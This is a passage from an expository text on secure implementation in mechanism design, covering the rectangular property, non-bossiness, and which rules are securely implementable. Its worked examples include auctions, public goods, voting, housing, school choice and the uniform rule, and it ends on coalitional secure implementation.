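so the two sides are equal for every agent.

4. By the rectangular property, $f(r) = f(\theta)$. Every Nash equilibrium therefore gives the right outcome.

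The second half of the proof is short because, in the direct mechanism of a strategy-proof rule, a list of reports is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each agent's report does as well for that agent as the truth would, given the others' reports. For such a rule, the rectangular property therefore means that every equilibrium of the direct mechanism gives the outcome the rule prescribes. Hagiwara states the characterisation in this form and calls the combined condition secure strategy-proofness. The first half of the proof matters more because it shows that if the direct mechanism fails, every other mechanism fails too.

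This gives a revelation principle for secure implementation. If any mechanism securely implements $f$, then $f$ has both properties, so its direct mechanism also securely implements $f$. The ordinary revelation principle is weaker, because the direct mechanism keeps the good equilibrium but may add bad ones. Here the designer only has to test the direct mechanism, since if it fails, every other mechanism fails too. For example, if she wants Vickrey's outcome, no extra messages, rounds or penalties can remove all the bad equilibria while keeping dominant strategies, so she has to choose a different rule or accept a weaker guarantee. Direct mechanisms are also easy to explain to experimental subjects, which Saijo and colleagues count as an advantage.

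### Lone lies and joint lies

The rectangular property rules out two kinds of trouble, and Saijo and colleagues show that it is equivalent to two simpler properties taken together.

One of these is non-bossiness, which requires that no agent's report can change the outcome without changing that agent's own utility. The auction violates it because Bob, who loses with an honest bid of 6, can raise Ann's price to 9 without affecting his own utility. Under a strategy-proof rule, a lie that leaves the liar's utility unchanged is a best reply to the others' honesty, so one liar is enough to produce a bad equilibrium.

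Non-bossiness follows from the rectangular property. Suppose only agent $i$ lies, and it is indifferent between its lie and the truth. The other agents are also indifferent between their reports and the truth, because their reports are already true. The rectangular property then implies that agent $i$'s lie can't change the outcome.

Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's original definition of non-bossiness is slightly weaker. It requires only that if a change in an agent's report doesn't change her own assignment, it doesn't change anyone else's. The two definitions differ when an agent gets something different but likes it equally well. Suppose Bob bids 10, and Ann, who values the object at 10, raises her bid from 10 to 11. She now wins for certain instead of by coin toss, but her payoff is 0 either way. This is consistent with the original definition because her assignment changes, but it violates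 the version used here because her utility doesn't.

Thomson doubts most of the usual arguments for the original version of non-bossiness, including the appeal of its name. The "boss" in the Satterthwaite–Sonnenschein rule never gets anything, so being bossy needn't be an advantage. Thomson thinks the main case for non-bossiness is that it often makes proofs easier. But secure implementation requires the utility version, because without it a single agent's lie can sustain a bad equilibrium.

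The other half is the outcome rectangular property. It says that for all $\theta$ and $r$,

$$\text{if } f(\theta_i, r_{-i}) = f(r) \text{ for every agent } i, \text{ then } f(\theta) = f(r).$$

If no agent can change the outcome by switching to a truthful report alone, the outcome must also stay the same when they all switch together. Majority voting fails this condition in the case of the three voters who all prefer a park but all vote for a car park. The car park still wins if only one of them votes honestly, but the park wins if all three do. Majority voting between these two options is nevertheless non-bossy if no voter is indifferent, since a voter who changes the winner always changes her own utility.

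Non-bossiness and the outcome rectangular property together imply the rectangular property. Suppose every agent is indifferent between its lie and the truth. Since each agent's utility is the same either way, non-bossiness implies that the outcome is too, so no agent alone can change the outcome by switching to the truth. By the outcome rectangular property, they can't change it by all switching together either. Conversely, the rectangular property implies the outcome rectangular property because an agent is always indifferent between two identical outcomes.

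The auction with two bidders fails only the non-bossiness half. The losing bid sets the price, so if the loser has lied, switching to a truthful bid changes the price and the outcome rectangular property doesn't apply. With a third bidder, the auction can fail both halves. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2019) gives an example in which the bidders' values are 10, 5 and 5, and both low-value bidders bid 6. If only one of them switches to a truthful bid, the price stays at 6, but if both do, it falls to 5.

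A designer whose only worry is that agents may choose the wrong dominant strategy can use a weaker condition. Weak non-bossiness requires that if an agent's lie can change the outcome, it also changes the agent's own utility against at least some reports by the others. Saijo and colleagues prove that a strategy-proof rule meets this condition exactly when every dominant strategy in its direct mechanism leads to the right outcome. The second-price auction meets it because any false bid leaves the bidder worse off against some rival bid. The Satterthwaite–Sonnenschein rule fails because the third person's report never affects his own utility.

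Bochet and Tumennasan show that the outcome rectangular property is also unnecessary if groups can abandon a bad equilibrium together, at least when preferences are strict.

### When agents don't know each other's types

Nash equilibrium suits agents who know each other's types, but many agents don't. Suppose each agent has a prior, which gives a probability to every possible list of types. A strategy now specifies a report for each type the agent might have. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its average utility under its own prior by changing its strategy.

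Saijo and colleagues prove that strategy-proofness and the rectangular property are enough here too. In every Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism, the outcome is right at every list of types that all the agents consider possible. This holds for any priors, even if they differ between agents.

The proof resembles the earlier one. Suppose there are finitely many types, and let $\sigma(\theta)$ be the equilibrium reports when the true types are $\theta$.

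1. Telling the truth for every type is one of agent $i$'s available strategies, so its equilibrium strategy does at least as well on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i(f(\sigma(\theta)))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i(f(\theta_i, \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average under agent $i$'s prior.

2. By strategy-proofness, truth does at least as well as the equilibrium report in each individual case, whatever the others report.

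3. If truth did strictly better in any case the agent considers possible, it would also do strictly better on average, which contradicts step 1. So the equilibrium report ties with the truth in every such case.

4. At any list of types that all the agents consider possible, every agent's report therefore ties with the truth. The rectangular property then gives $f(\sigma(\theta)) = f(\theta)$.

The same reasoning covers agents who randomise their reports, even if they coordinate through a shared random signal. If a report is never better than the truth, it can match the truth on average only by matching it in every case that might arise.

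Uncertainty alone doesn't remove the auction's bad equilibria. If values lie between 0 and 20, Bob could always bid 20 and Ann always bid 0. Whatever their values, each would get the same payoff by bidding truthfully instead, so the probabilities they assign to those values make no difference.

Hagiwara studies a weaker requirement for agents who know only their own types. It still requires dominant strategies, but it rules out only the bad strategies that form a Nash equilibrium at every possible list of types. Some rules that aren't securely implementable meet this requirement, but the auction doesn't, because those constant bids of 20 and 0 are best replies to each other whatever the bidders' values are.

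### What the designer need not know

In Roger Myerson's optimal auction, the seller bases her reserve price on the probability distribution of the bidders' values, so if she is wrong about the distribution, she sets the wrong reserve. A designer using a securely implementable rule doesn't need to know the agents' priors, whether those priors agree, or how much the agents know about one another. She does need to know which types are possible, and the guarantee about equilibria helps her only if the agents reach an equilibrium.

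Another approach is to ask the agents for their priors. Saijo and colleagues discuss a mechanism by Jaewon Choi and Taesung Kim in which agents who share a prior report it along with their preferences. The mechanism can implement a rule that isn't strategy-proof, but it is complex, and it may be hard to rule out equilibria in which everyone reports the same wrong prior.

The two conditions are also necessary if the designer can't rule out that the agents know each other's types. An agent who is certain of the others' types has a prior that puts all its probability on one list of types. If all the agents are certain of the true list, a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so the designer needs secure implementation as a special case.

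The designer can't implement more rules by dropping the requirement of dominant strategies. Suppose she asks only that, whatever the priors, honest reporting be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism and every such equilibrium give the right outcome. This must hold even when the agents know each other's types. In that case, honesty is an equilibrium exactly when no agent gains by lying while the others are honest, which is the naive check. With private values, passing this check for every list of types implies strategy-proofness, so she ends up with the same two conditions.

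*Robust and secure implementation* (Adachi, 2014) extends the result to full robust implementation, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's standard, which requires the right outcome across a very wide range of beliefs. With private values, a rule can meet this standard exactly when it is securely implementable.

### Leaving out implausible equilibria

A designer might accept a mechanism if people are unlikely to play its bad equilibria. Velez and Brown count an equilibrium as plausible if it is the limit of imperfect behaviour in which agents choose reports with higher expected utility more often. Experiments broadly support this pattern. Under a strategy-proof rule, agents in a plausible equilibrium report truthfully at least as often as they would by picking reports at random.

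This is enough to remove the bad equilibrium in the park vote. If each voter is sometimes honest and sometimes not, the other two votes will sometimes split, and then a voter who prefers the park makes it lose by voting for the car park, so lying is no longer a best reply. Velez and Brown prove that the direct mechanism gives the right outcome in every plausible equilibrium, whatever prior the agents share, if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy. The outcome rectangular property is no longer required.

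The auction can still fail because it is bossy. Its plausible equilibria never give the object to the wrong bidder, which rules out the bids of 0 and 20. But the price can be wrong. Suppose bids must be 1, 2 or 3, and the bidders know that their values are 3 and 2. In one plausible equilibrium, the high-value bidder bids 3 and the other bids 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the seller gets 1 instead of 2 half the time.

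If the bidders share a prior that gives every combination of values some chance, this problem disappears too, because any false bid might lower the bidder's payoff. Strategy-proofness and weak non-bossiness are then enough. But if the chance is tiny, so is the expected loss from lying, and the guarantee may hold only when behaviour is extremely close to equilibrium. The guarantee also requires every agent to be honest at least some of the time, whatever its reason for lying, whereas secure implementation covers every equilibrium.

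### The private-values assumption

The proofs all assume that an agent's utility depends only on the outcome and its own type. The designer can therefore compare an agent's utility from lying with its utility from telling the truth without knowing whether the other agents' reports are true.

The comparison can fail when one agent's information affects another's payoff. In the oil field example, Ann does best to be honest if Bob is, but if he inflates his estimate, she can do better by lying too. The inequality in step 3 of the sufficiency proof then no longer holds.

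A designer can still require that honesty be a dominant strategy in such settings, but Hagiwara notes that interesting rules with this property are difficult to find. The assumption can also fail in an ordinary auction. A bidder who wants a painting for her living room may know what it is worth to her, but if she plans to resell it, its value to her depends partly on what the other bidders know.

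## Which rules can be securely implemented

Suppose a designer must choose how many hours a day to run a fountain shared by two neighbours, Nora and Sam. The fountain costs nothing to run. Nora would like 2 hours and Sam would like 6. Each suffers a monetary loss equal to the square of the gap between the chosen time and their favourite. The designer wants the smallest total loss, so she should choose the average, 4 hours.

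She can't just average the favourites they report, because Sam would report 10 and get his 6 hours. A Groves mechanism, named after the economist Theodore Groves, uses payments to remove this incentive to exaggerate. Each agent receives the others' reported payoff from the decision, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Here the payoffs are losses, so Sam pays the designer the loss implied by Nora's report, and Nora pays the loss implied by Sam's.

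If Nora reports $n$ and Sam reports $s$, the fountain runs for $(n+s)/2$ hours, and Sam's loss and payment add up to

$$\left(\frac{n+s}{2}-6\right)^2+\left(\frac{n+s}{2}-n\right)^2=\frac{(s-6)^2}{2}+\frac{(n-6)^2}{2}.$$

Sam cannot affect the last term. The term before it is zero if he reports 6 and positive otherwise, so 6 is his only best reply, whatever Nora reports. Here are some of his options when she reports 2.

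| Sam's report | Hours | Sam's loss | Sam's payment | Total cost to Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 (true) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

By the same calculation, Nora's only best reply is always 2. The mechanism therefore has exactly one Nash equilibrium, the honest one, and works for both naive and strategic neighbours.

To achieve this security, the designer collects 4 from each neighbour. She can give Nora a rebate that depends only on Sam's report, and Sam one that depends only on Nora's, without affecting their incentives. But these rebates can't always add up to exactly what she collects, because the total, $(n-s)^2/2$, contains the product $ns$.

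### Decisions that can vary smoothly

The fountain is secure, unlike the second-price auction, because any change in Sam's report changes the running time, whereas Bob can change a losing bid without changing who wins. The form of the payments doesn't explain the difference, since both are Groves mechanisms.

Saijo and colleagues prove a general version of this for decisions that can vary smoothly. Suppose exactly one decision is best for each list of types, and it is never at the edge of what is possible. A Groves mechanism is then secure if and only if no agent can change anyone's payment without changing the decision. This is because, at the best decision, the agents' marginal values (what each would gain from slightly more) add up to the marginal cost. If an agent can switch from a lie to the truth without changing the decision, its marginal value there must be the same under both reports.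 So if all the agents switch together, the marginal values still add up to the marginal cost, and the decision stays the same.

This covers a standard model of a divisible public good, such as a park whose size can vary. Each resident's value for the park is a number only that resident knows, multiplied by a common function of the park's size. Any change in a reported number changes the best size, so every Groves mechanism for this problem is secure. The same is true of the fountain.

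The result can extend to decisions at the edge of the possible range, such as giving someone none of a good. Suppose several people divide one cake and can also make payments. Each has a keenness $k$ and values a share $x$ at $k(2x - x^2/2)$, so the value per unit falls from $2k$ for the first crumb to $k$ for the last crumb of a whole cake. If keenness always lies between 3 and 5, the first crumb is worth at least 6 per unit and the last at most 5, so nobody should get the whole cake. With three or more people, though, someone may get none, and that person can often misreport their keenness slightly without changing anything.

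Saijo and colleagues show that these lies are harmless if each person's payment equals the enjoyment the others report from their own cake, plus a fixed sum. Someone with no cake has a reported enjoyment of zero, so their lie doesn't affect anyone's payment. If the extra sum varied with the others' reports, such a lie could change someone else's payment, and the rule would no longer be secure.

The cake rule also fails if one person might get everything. Let keenness range from 1 to 10, and suppose that Nora and Sam both have a keenness of 3, so each should get half. If Nora reports 10 and Sam reports 1, Nora gets the whole cake. If either of them alone switched to the truth, Nora would still get the whole cake, and the person who switched would get the same payment as before. These two lies are therefore an equilibrium, even though either lie would leave the liar 0.75 worse off if the other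 person were honest. In this equilibrium, the cake is worth 4.5 in total instead of the 5.25 it would be worth if they shared it equally.

Serial cost sharing, devised by Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker, avoids this problem. It applies when people share the cost of producing a good and each extra unit costs at least as much as the last. The person who takes the least pays an equal share of what it would cost if everyone took that amount, and the rule divides the remaining cost among the others in the same way. For example, if Nora takes 1 unit, Sam takes 3, and the cost is the square of the total amount, Nora pays half the cost of 2 units, which is 2, and Sam pays the other 14. Sam can't raise Nora's bill by taking more. Saijo and colleagues prove that this rule is secure even when some people take nothing. Unlike the fountain's payments, the payments under this rule always add up to exactly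 the cost.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose Nora and Sam must instead decide whether to build a footbridge. After paying their shares of the cost, Nora would gain 3 from it and Sam would gain 1. The designer wants to build it if the total gain is positive, as it is here. But suppose Nora reports −2 and Sam reports −4. If only Nora switches to the truth, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and if only Sam does, it is −2 + 1 = −1. Neither can get the bridge built by being honest alone, although both want it.

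A mechanism can't use payments to reward honesty if honesty is to be a dominant strategy. Suppose two reports led to the same decision but one paid more. An agent whose honest report paid less would then lie. So whenever a lie leaves the decision unchanged, it must also leave the liar's payment unchanged. Saijo and colleagues use this argument to prove that no mechanism can securely implement a rule that always maximises the total gain from a yes-or-no project, even if the designer is willing to lose money.

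They do find a secure veto rule for a less ambitious designer. Everyone votes, and the project goes ahead only if nobody objects. The designer always accepts the status quo, and accepts the project whenever it harms no one. Anyone the project would harm can block it, so every equilibrium gives an acceptable outcome. But Nora and Sam may still both vote against a bridge they both want. That equilibrium counts as acceptable because it keeps the status quo.

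### Votes, houses and school places

The fountain example depends on payments as well as on a smoothly varying decision. Suppose three residents vote on where along a street to put a bus stop. Each has a favourite house number and likes the stop less the further it is from there. The median rule, which picks the middle of the three reported favourites, is strategy-proof, because a resident who misreports can only move the median away from their own favourite. But if all three want the stop at number 80 and report number 10, it goes to number 10, and no resident can change this alone.

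Saijo and colleagues prove that every secure rule for this kind of vote has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the outcomes the rule can select. To see how the proof begins, suppose the rule can place the stop anywhere from number 10 to number 80. The stop goes to 10 if everyone reports 10, and to 80 if everyone reports 80. Now suppose everyone reports 10 and no resident could move the stop by being the only one to switch to 80. The outcome rectangular property would then keep the stop at 10 even if they all switched, but in that case it must go to 80. So at least one resident can move the stop alone, and the rest of the proof extends this resident's power to all other cases. A designer can avoid having a dictator by accepting several outcomes in some cases, as the veto rule does, but she must then sometimes accept an outcome when everyone prefers another.

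Owners who want to exchange houses face a similar problem. In the top trading cycles procedure, each owner points to the house they like best, owners who form a ring trade, and the rest repeat the process. If two owners prefer each other's houses but each points to their own, they don't trade, and neither can bring about a trade alone.

Fujinaka and Wakayama (2008), in *Secure implementation in Shapley-Scarf housing markets*, show that any secure rule that never leaves an owner worse off must forbid all trade. Their proof takes only a few steps:

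1. Suppose every owner claims to like their own house best. The rule can't make anyone worse off according to their report, so everyone keeps their house.
2. Suppose one owner switches to the truth. The others must still keep their houses, so this owner keeps theirs too.
3. No owner can therefore change the outcome alone. By the rectangular property, the outcome must also stay the same if everyone switches to the truth, so nobody trades then either.

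If the designer insists on efficiency instead, Fujinaka and Wakayama find that only sequential dictatorships are secure. One person picks first, and that person's choice may determine who picks next. The rule that lets Mia choose her room before Leo is a simple example. Allowing payments doesn't help here, although it did with the fountain. In related work, they found that when people can trade indivisible objects for money, the only secure rules are those that ignore the reports.

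Secure implementation is harder to judge for school places, because it depends on the schools' priorities. Under deferred acceptance, students apply to schools in the order they rank them. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. Suppose North School and South School have one place each. Eva prefers North, where Max has priority, and Max prefers South, where Eva has priority. If both rank the schools honestly, both get their first choice. If both put the school where they have priority at the top of their list, they get those schools instead, and neither can do better by changing only their own ranking. If Eva ranks the schools truthfully, for example, North rejects her in favour of Max, and she still ends up at South.

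*New necessary and sufficient conditions for secure implementation* (Mizukami and Wakayama, 2017) shows that deferred acceptance is secure under some priorities but not others. For example, if every school ranks the students in the same order, the students in effect choose places in that order, and this procedure is secure.

The students' possible preferences matter too if we ask only for Hagiwara's weaker guarantee, which rules out only bad strategies that form an equilibrium for every possible list of types. This guarantee fails if Eva and Max always prefer either school to no school. But it holds if we add a possible type of Eva who wants North and prefers no place to South. If Max always asks for North, this Eva won't apply to South, so a Max who wants South could get it by being honest. Playing safe is then no longer an equilibrium for every list of types.

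Bochet and Sakai (2010), in *Secure implementation in allotment economies*, study how to divide a fixed amount of something, such as ten hours of work, among people who each have an ideal amount and can't make payments. As Velez and Brown summarise the results, the only secure rule that treats people symmetrically is equal division, which ignores the reports. With two people, the only secure and efficient rules are priority rules, under which one person gets their ideal amount and the other gets the rest. Under the uniform rule, the best-known alternative, some equilibria give a wrong division that no one can correct alone.

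### A market that checks the count

In all these failures, each liar could return to the truth without losing anything. *Market tallies* (Vaccari 2026) describes a mechanism where this isn't the case. Sellers know the quality of their goods, buyers know how much they value quality, and a registry has reliable counts of each type of trader. Before the traders report, the registry announces a number calculated from these counts. The mechanism then repeats the calculation using the reports. If the two numbers match, it arranges the trades that would be best if the reports were true, at prices halfway between the seller's reported cost and the buyer's reported value. Otherwise, it cancels all trade.

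The announcement needs to reveal very little. With two qualities and two types of buyer, the registry need only announce whether the number of high-quality sellers plus the number of high-value buyers is odd or even. A single lie changes this total by one, so the mechanism detects it. In general, however many traders there are, the registry needs only as many possible announcements as there are qualities or buyer types, whichever is larger. Naive traders will be honest because each expects the others to be honest, so a lie would only get the market cancelled.

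However, two lies can cancel out. In an example from Vaccari, one seller has a high-quality good, another has a low-quality good, and neither has any costs. The two buyers value the goods as follows.

| | High-quality good | Low-quality good |
|---|---|---|
| High-value buyer | 10 | 5 |
| Low-value buyer | 6 | 4 |

The best trades give the better good to the high-value buyer, for a total gain of 14. Suppose that each buyer instead claims to be the other type. The counts still match, so the low-value buyer gets the better good for 5 and the high-value buyer gets the other good for 2. The total gain falls to 11. The low-value buyer gains 1 instead of the 2 that honesty by both would have brought, and the high-value buyer gains 3 instead of 5. But if only one of them switches to the truth, the counts no longer match and everyone gets nothing, so the same penalty that deters lying when everyone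 else is honest deters each buyer from telling the truth here.

Publishing the full counts doesn't remove this equilibrium, because swapping types leaves the counts unchanged. It also leaves equilibria with no trade. If the reported counts contain two errors, no single trader can correct both, so the market stays closed. Vaccari claims only that honesty is an equilibrium, and suggests that ruling out the others would take additional measures such as audits, penalties, checks on named individuals or a chance to revise rejected reports. The mechanism also fails the other half of secure implementation, because honesty isn't a dominant strategy for a buyer who expects the other buyer to lie.

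### Is the demand too strong?

Studies of secure implementation now cover voting, public goods, exchange, production, queues, housing and schools. Nishizaki (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Mechanism Design with Boundedly Rational Agents*, concludes from them that non-trivial secure rules are rare, with exceptions in public-good, exchange and production economies. Secure implementation may be too strict a standard, since it rules out the median rule, top trading cycles and often deferred acceptance.

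The case for a weaker standard is strongest for rules whose only fault is that several lies, each harmless alone, can do damage together. The table below, based on Velez and Brown's classification, separates these rules from those under which a single agent can do damage without any loss to itself.

| Rule | Can one costless lie change the outcome? | Can lies that are harmless one at a time change it together? |
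|---|---|---|
| Choosing in a fixed order | No | No |
| Top trading cycles | No | Yes |
| Median rule | No | Yes |
| Uniform rule | No | Yes |
| Second-price auction, three or more bidders | Yes | Yes |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes, under some priorities | Yes, under some priorities |

The bad equilibria of top trading cycles, the median rule and the uniform rule are implausible by Velez and Brown's standard, which assumes that people more often choose reports that give them better outcomes. For example, an owner who wants to swap houses gains nothing by pointing to her own, and she risks missing a trade if there is any chance that the other owner points to hers. So both owners will tend to abandon the no-trade equilibrium. In housing problems with as many houses as people, a large family of efficient rules, including top trading cycles, meets this weaker standard, whereas only sequential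 dictatorships can be securely implemented.

The argument is weaker for deferred acceptance. A student can apply to a school that later rejects her and meanwhile displace someone else, whose next application displaces a third student. This can change where others go without changing her own place, and she has no reason to avoid it if she knows everyone's preferences. Velez and Brown also note that their result concerns which equilibria people might settle into. It doesn't predict that people will be honest before they reach one, and subjects in experiments with top trading cycles do misreport.

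One could also assume that agents are partially honest, meaning that they tell the truth unless a lie would benefit them. Nishizaki cites a result by the economist Alejandro Saporiti that every strategy-proof rule is then securely implementable. Lying never benefits an agent under a strategy-proof rule, so partially honest agents won't take part in a bad equilibrium. This removes all the failures above except the one in Vaccari's market, where honesty isn't dominant and each lying buyer would lose by switching to the truth. But the assumption rules out the losing bidder who raises the winner's price out of spite.

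Saijo and colleagues defend their standard as a benchmark for experiments. They argue that if people don't behave well even in secure mechanisms, there is little hope for any others. If people behave well only in secure mechanisms, comparing these with less demanding ones may show what went wrong. This is a good reason to study secure mechanisms, but it doesn't help a designer who has to assign school places under priorities that make security impossible.

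The fountain is limited even as a benchmark, because its honest report is the only best reply. Success there might come from the fact that lying leaves people worse off, and have little to do with the absence of bad equilibria. The cake rule would be a more revealing test, with at least three people and a range of keenness narrow enough that nobody should get the whole cake. Someone who gets no cake can often lie without being worse off, yet every equilibrium still gives the right division.

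## Coalitions that break bad equilibria and coalitions that collude

Three voters all prefer a park to a car park, but all vote for the car park. None of them can change the result alone, so their votes form a bad equilibrium when voters act one at a time. But if any two of them switch to honest votes together, the park wins and both are better off.

In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter kind of equilibrium that takes joint moves into account. A list of messages is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group of agents can change its messages together so that some member gains and no member loses. A single agent counts as a group, so every strong Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The unanimous vote for the car park is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one.

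A rule is group strategy-proof if no group can lie in a way that benefits at least one member and hurts none, assuming everyone outside the group is honest.

Bochet and Tumennasan use these ideas to define coalitional secure implementation. A mechanism achieves it for a social choice function $f$ if it meets two conditions for every list of true types $\theta$:

1. Some dominant strategies lead to $f(\theta)$ and also form a strong Nash equilibrium.
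2. Every strong Nash equilibrium leads to $f(\theta)$.

The first condition is harder to meet than its counterpart in secure implementation, because groups as well as individuals must now have no reason to lie. The second is easier to meet, because the designer can ignore any bad equilibrium that a group would abandon. Majority voting between two options meets both conditions if no voter is indifferent, because a group can change the honest result only with the help of someone who prefers that result.

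### How a group returns to the truth

Bochet and Tumennasan's main theorem concerns agents who care only about their own assignments, such as rooms or houses, and who may rank them in any order without ties. In this setting, the direct mechanism achieves coalitional secure implementation if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy. The rule no longer needs the outcome rectangular property, which excluded top trading cycles from secure implementation.

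The proof shows that a group can always break a bad equilibrium by telling the truth. Suppose the true types are $\theta$, the agents report $r$, and $f(r)$ is the wrong outcome.

1. Let some of the liars return to the truth while everyone else's report stays the same. If all the liars return, the outcome becomes $f(\theta)$, so at least one group can change the outcome this way. Let $S$ be a smallest such group.

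2. Pick any member $i$ of $S$. If all the other members return to the truth and $i$ keeps lying, the outcome is still $f(r)$, because no group smaller than $S$ can change it.

3. Now let $i$ return too. By strategy-proofness, $i$ does at least as well as it did under $f(r)$.

4. If $i$ did only equally well, non-bossiness would keep the outcome at $f(r)$. But the return of the whole group changes the outcome, so $i$ must be strictly better off.

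5. The same is true of every other member of $S$, so they all gain.

In the park vote, any two voters form such a group, and they need only agree to be honest.

But people outside the group may lose. Suppose three residents want a bus stop at numbers 10, 20 and 40 respectively, and the median rule places it at the middle report. If all three report 10, the stop goes to number 10. The residents who prefer 20 and 40 can move it to number 20 if they both report honestly, but this leaves the resident who prefers 10 worse off.

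### Why a group can't gain by lying

The theorem also implies that no group can profit by lying. Suppose, to the contrary, that truthful reports lead to outcome $x$ and that a group can lie to reach an outcome $y$ that its members prefer. Consider a third set of reports, in which each member ranks their assignment under $y$ first and their assignment under $x$ second.

Suppose the members switch from honest reports to these new reports one at a time. The first to switch can't get her assignment under $y$, because the switch would then have been a profitable lie. She also can't get anything she now ranks below her assignment under $x$, because an agent whose true ranking was the new one could then gain by reporting the old one, which strategy-proofness rules out. So her assignment stays the same, and by non-bossiness so does everyone else's. Repeating this for each member shows that the new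 reports lead to $x$.

Now suppose the members make the same switches starting from the group's lies. Each member ranks first what she is already getting, so she keeps it and nothing else changes. This time the new reports lead to $y$, a contradiction.

The argument requires the new rankings to be possible types. Without enough possible types, a rule can be secure against individuals and still be vulnerable to collusion. In the shared fountain example, when Nora and Sam honestly report 2 and 6 hours, the fountain runs for 4 hours, at a total cost of 8 to each. If both report 4, it still runs for 4 hours but neither pays anything, so each one's total cost falls to 4.

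Honest reporting is the only Nash equilibrium in the fountain example, but Nora and Sam both do better with this joint lie, so the example has no strong Nash equilibrium. They face a prisoner's dilemma in which reporting honestly counts as defecting. If Nora reports 4 as agreed, Sam can cut his cost from 4 to 2 by honestly reporting 6.

### The auction, where talking makes things worse

If Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 20 in their second-price auction, Bob gets the object for nothing. These bids survive joint deviations because Ann can't gain without Bob's help, and Bob is already getting the best outcome the auction can give him.

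Honest bids of 10 and 6 are not a strong Nash equilibrium, because Bob can lower his bid to 0, which saves Ann 6 and costs him nothing. The price is zero in every strong Nash equilibrium, because the loser can always lower a positive price at no cost to himself. The designer wants Ann to pay 6, so every strong equilibrium is bad.

This analysis assumes that the bidders can't pay each other. If they can, Ann might pay Bob 8 to step aside. He would get 8 instead of 6, and she would get 2 instead of nothing. The object would then go to Ann, who values it more, but the seller would still collect nothing.

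The results also depend on how a group's gain is defined. Kivinen and Tumennasan (2021), in *Robust group strategy-proofness*, count a joint lie only if every member is strictly better off. Honest bids pass this weaker test, because Bob can gain only by winning, and then Ann loses her profit of 4. But more bad equilibria pass it too. If Ann bids 5 and Bob bids 20, Bob wins and pays 5. Ann could help him by lowering her bid, but she would gain nothing, so this doesn't count as a gain for the pair under the weaker test.

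### Ties and extra messages

When agents can be indifferent between outcomes, Bochet and Tumennasan use the group reversal property. The property holds if, whenever false reports $r$ lead to the wrong outcome, some group can change its reports so that one member gains and none loses, judged by their true types. The group's new reports may also be false. The direct mechanism achieves coalitional secure implementation exactly when the rule is group strategy-proof and has the group reversal property, and the auction meets neither condition.

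Every strategy-proof and non-bossy rule has the group reversal property, by the five-step proof above. But this depends on defining non-bossiness in terms of utility. The original definition concerns only assignments, and under that definition a rule can be strategy-proof and non-bossy without being group strategy-proof.

An example adapted from Bochet and Tumennasan shows why. Three flatmates have three rooms, and the rule uses only Mia's report. If she says she likes room A at least as much as room B, she gets A, Leo gets B and the third flatmate gets C. Otherwise Mia gets B, Leo gets C and the third flatmate gets A. Mia can't affect the others without changing her own room. But if she is indifferent between A and B, and Leo prefers C to B, he can ask her to say that she prefers B, which leaves her no worse off.

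The revelation principle also fails for coalitional secure implementation, so a more elaborate mechanism can sometimes succeed where the direct one fails. In Bochet and Tumennasan's example, the right outcome is a, but the first two of three agents can lie together and get d, which they both prefer. The designer can fix this by giving the third agent two messages for the same type. The third agent is always indifferent between them, but one changes the result of the joint lie from d to k, which the other two like less than a. If the third agent sends that message, the other two have no reason to lie.

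Sometimes, though, the first two agents really do have the types they would otherwise have pretended to have, so d is the right outcome. They then both prefer d to k, and the third agent can switch to the other message without becoming worse off. In a direct mechanism, the third agent has only one honest report, so it doesn't have this choice.

No extra message can prevent the lie in the fountain example, because everyone takes part in it. In any mechanism that gives the right outcomes, Nora and Sam can send the messages they would send if they both really wanted 4 hours.

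### Dividing hours with the uniform rule

The uniform rule shows what groups can repair when nobody can trade favours as cheaply as Bob. It divides a fixed amount among people who each have an ideal share and like a share less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. If their ideals add up to more than the available amount, everyone gets their ideal up to a common cap. If the ideals add up to less, everyone gets their ideal or a common floor, whichever is higher. In symbols, if person $i$ reports an ideal of $p_i$ and there are $H$ hours to divide, their share is

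$$x_i = \begin{cases} \min\{p_i, \lambda\} & \text{if } \sum_j p_j \ge H, \\ \max\{p_i, \lambda\} & \text{if } \sum_j p_j \le H, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the cap or floor that makes the shares add up to $H$.

Suppose Ines, Jon and Kai share a 6-hour job and would ideally work 1, 2 and 4 hours, the numbers in an example from Bochet and Tumennasan.

| Who is honest | Reports (Ines, Jon, Kai) | Hours received |
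|---|---|---|
| All three | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Only Jon | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Ines and Jon | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Jon and Kai | 2, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |

When all three report 2, Ines works an hour more than she would like and Kai works two hours less than he would like. Neither can fix this alone, because Ines can shed an hour only if someone else has asked for more, and Kai can gain one only if someone else has asked for less. If both report honestly, Ines's spare hour goes to Kai, and both are better off.

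This example has infinitely many bad equilibria. For instance, reports of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 are also an equilibrium, and each person gets exactly what they report. In general, the equilibrium divisions are

$$(1 + t,\; 2,\; 3 - t) \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Ines and Kai both want $t$ to be as small as possible, and Jon gets 2 hours regardless. Honesty gives $t = 0$, so no one prefers another equilibrium to honesty.

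### When everyone prefers the truth

An outcome Pareto-dominates another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. If honesty Pareto-dominates every bad equilibrium, the agents, unlike the residents choosing a bus stop, have no conflict of interest over returning to honesty.

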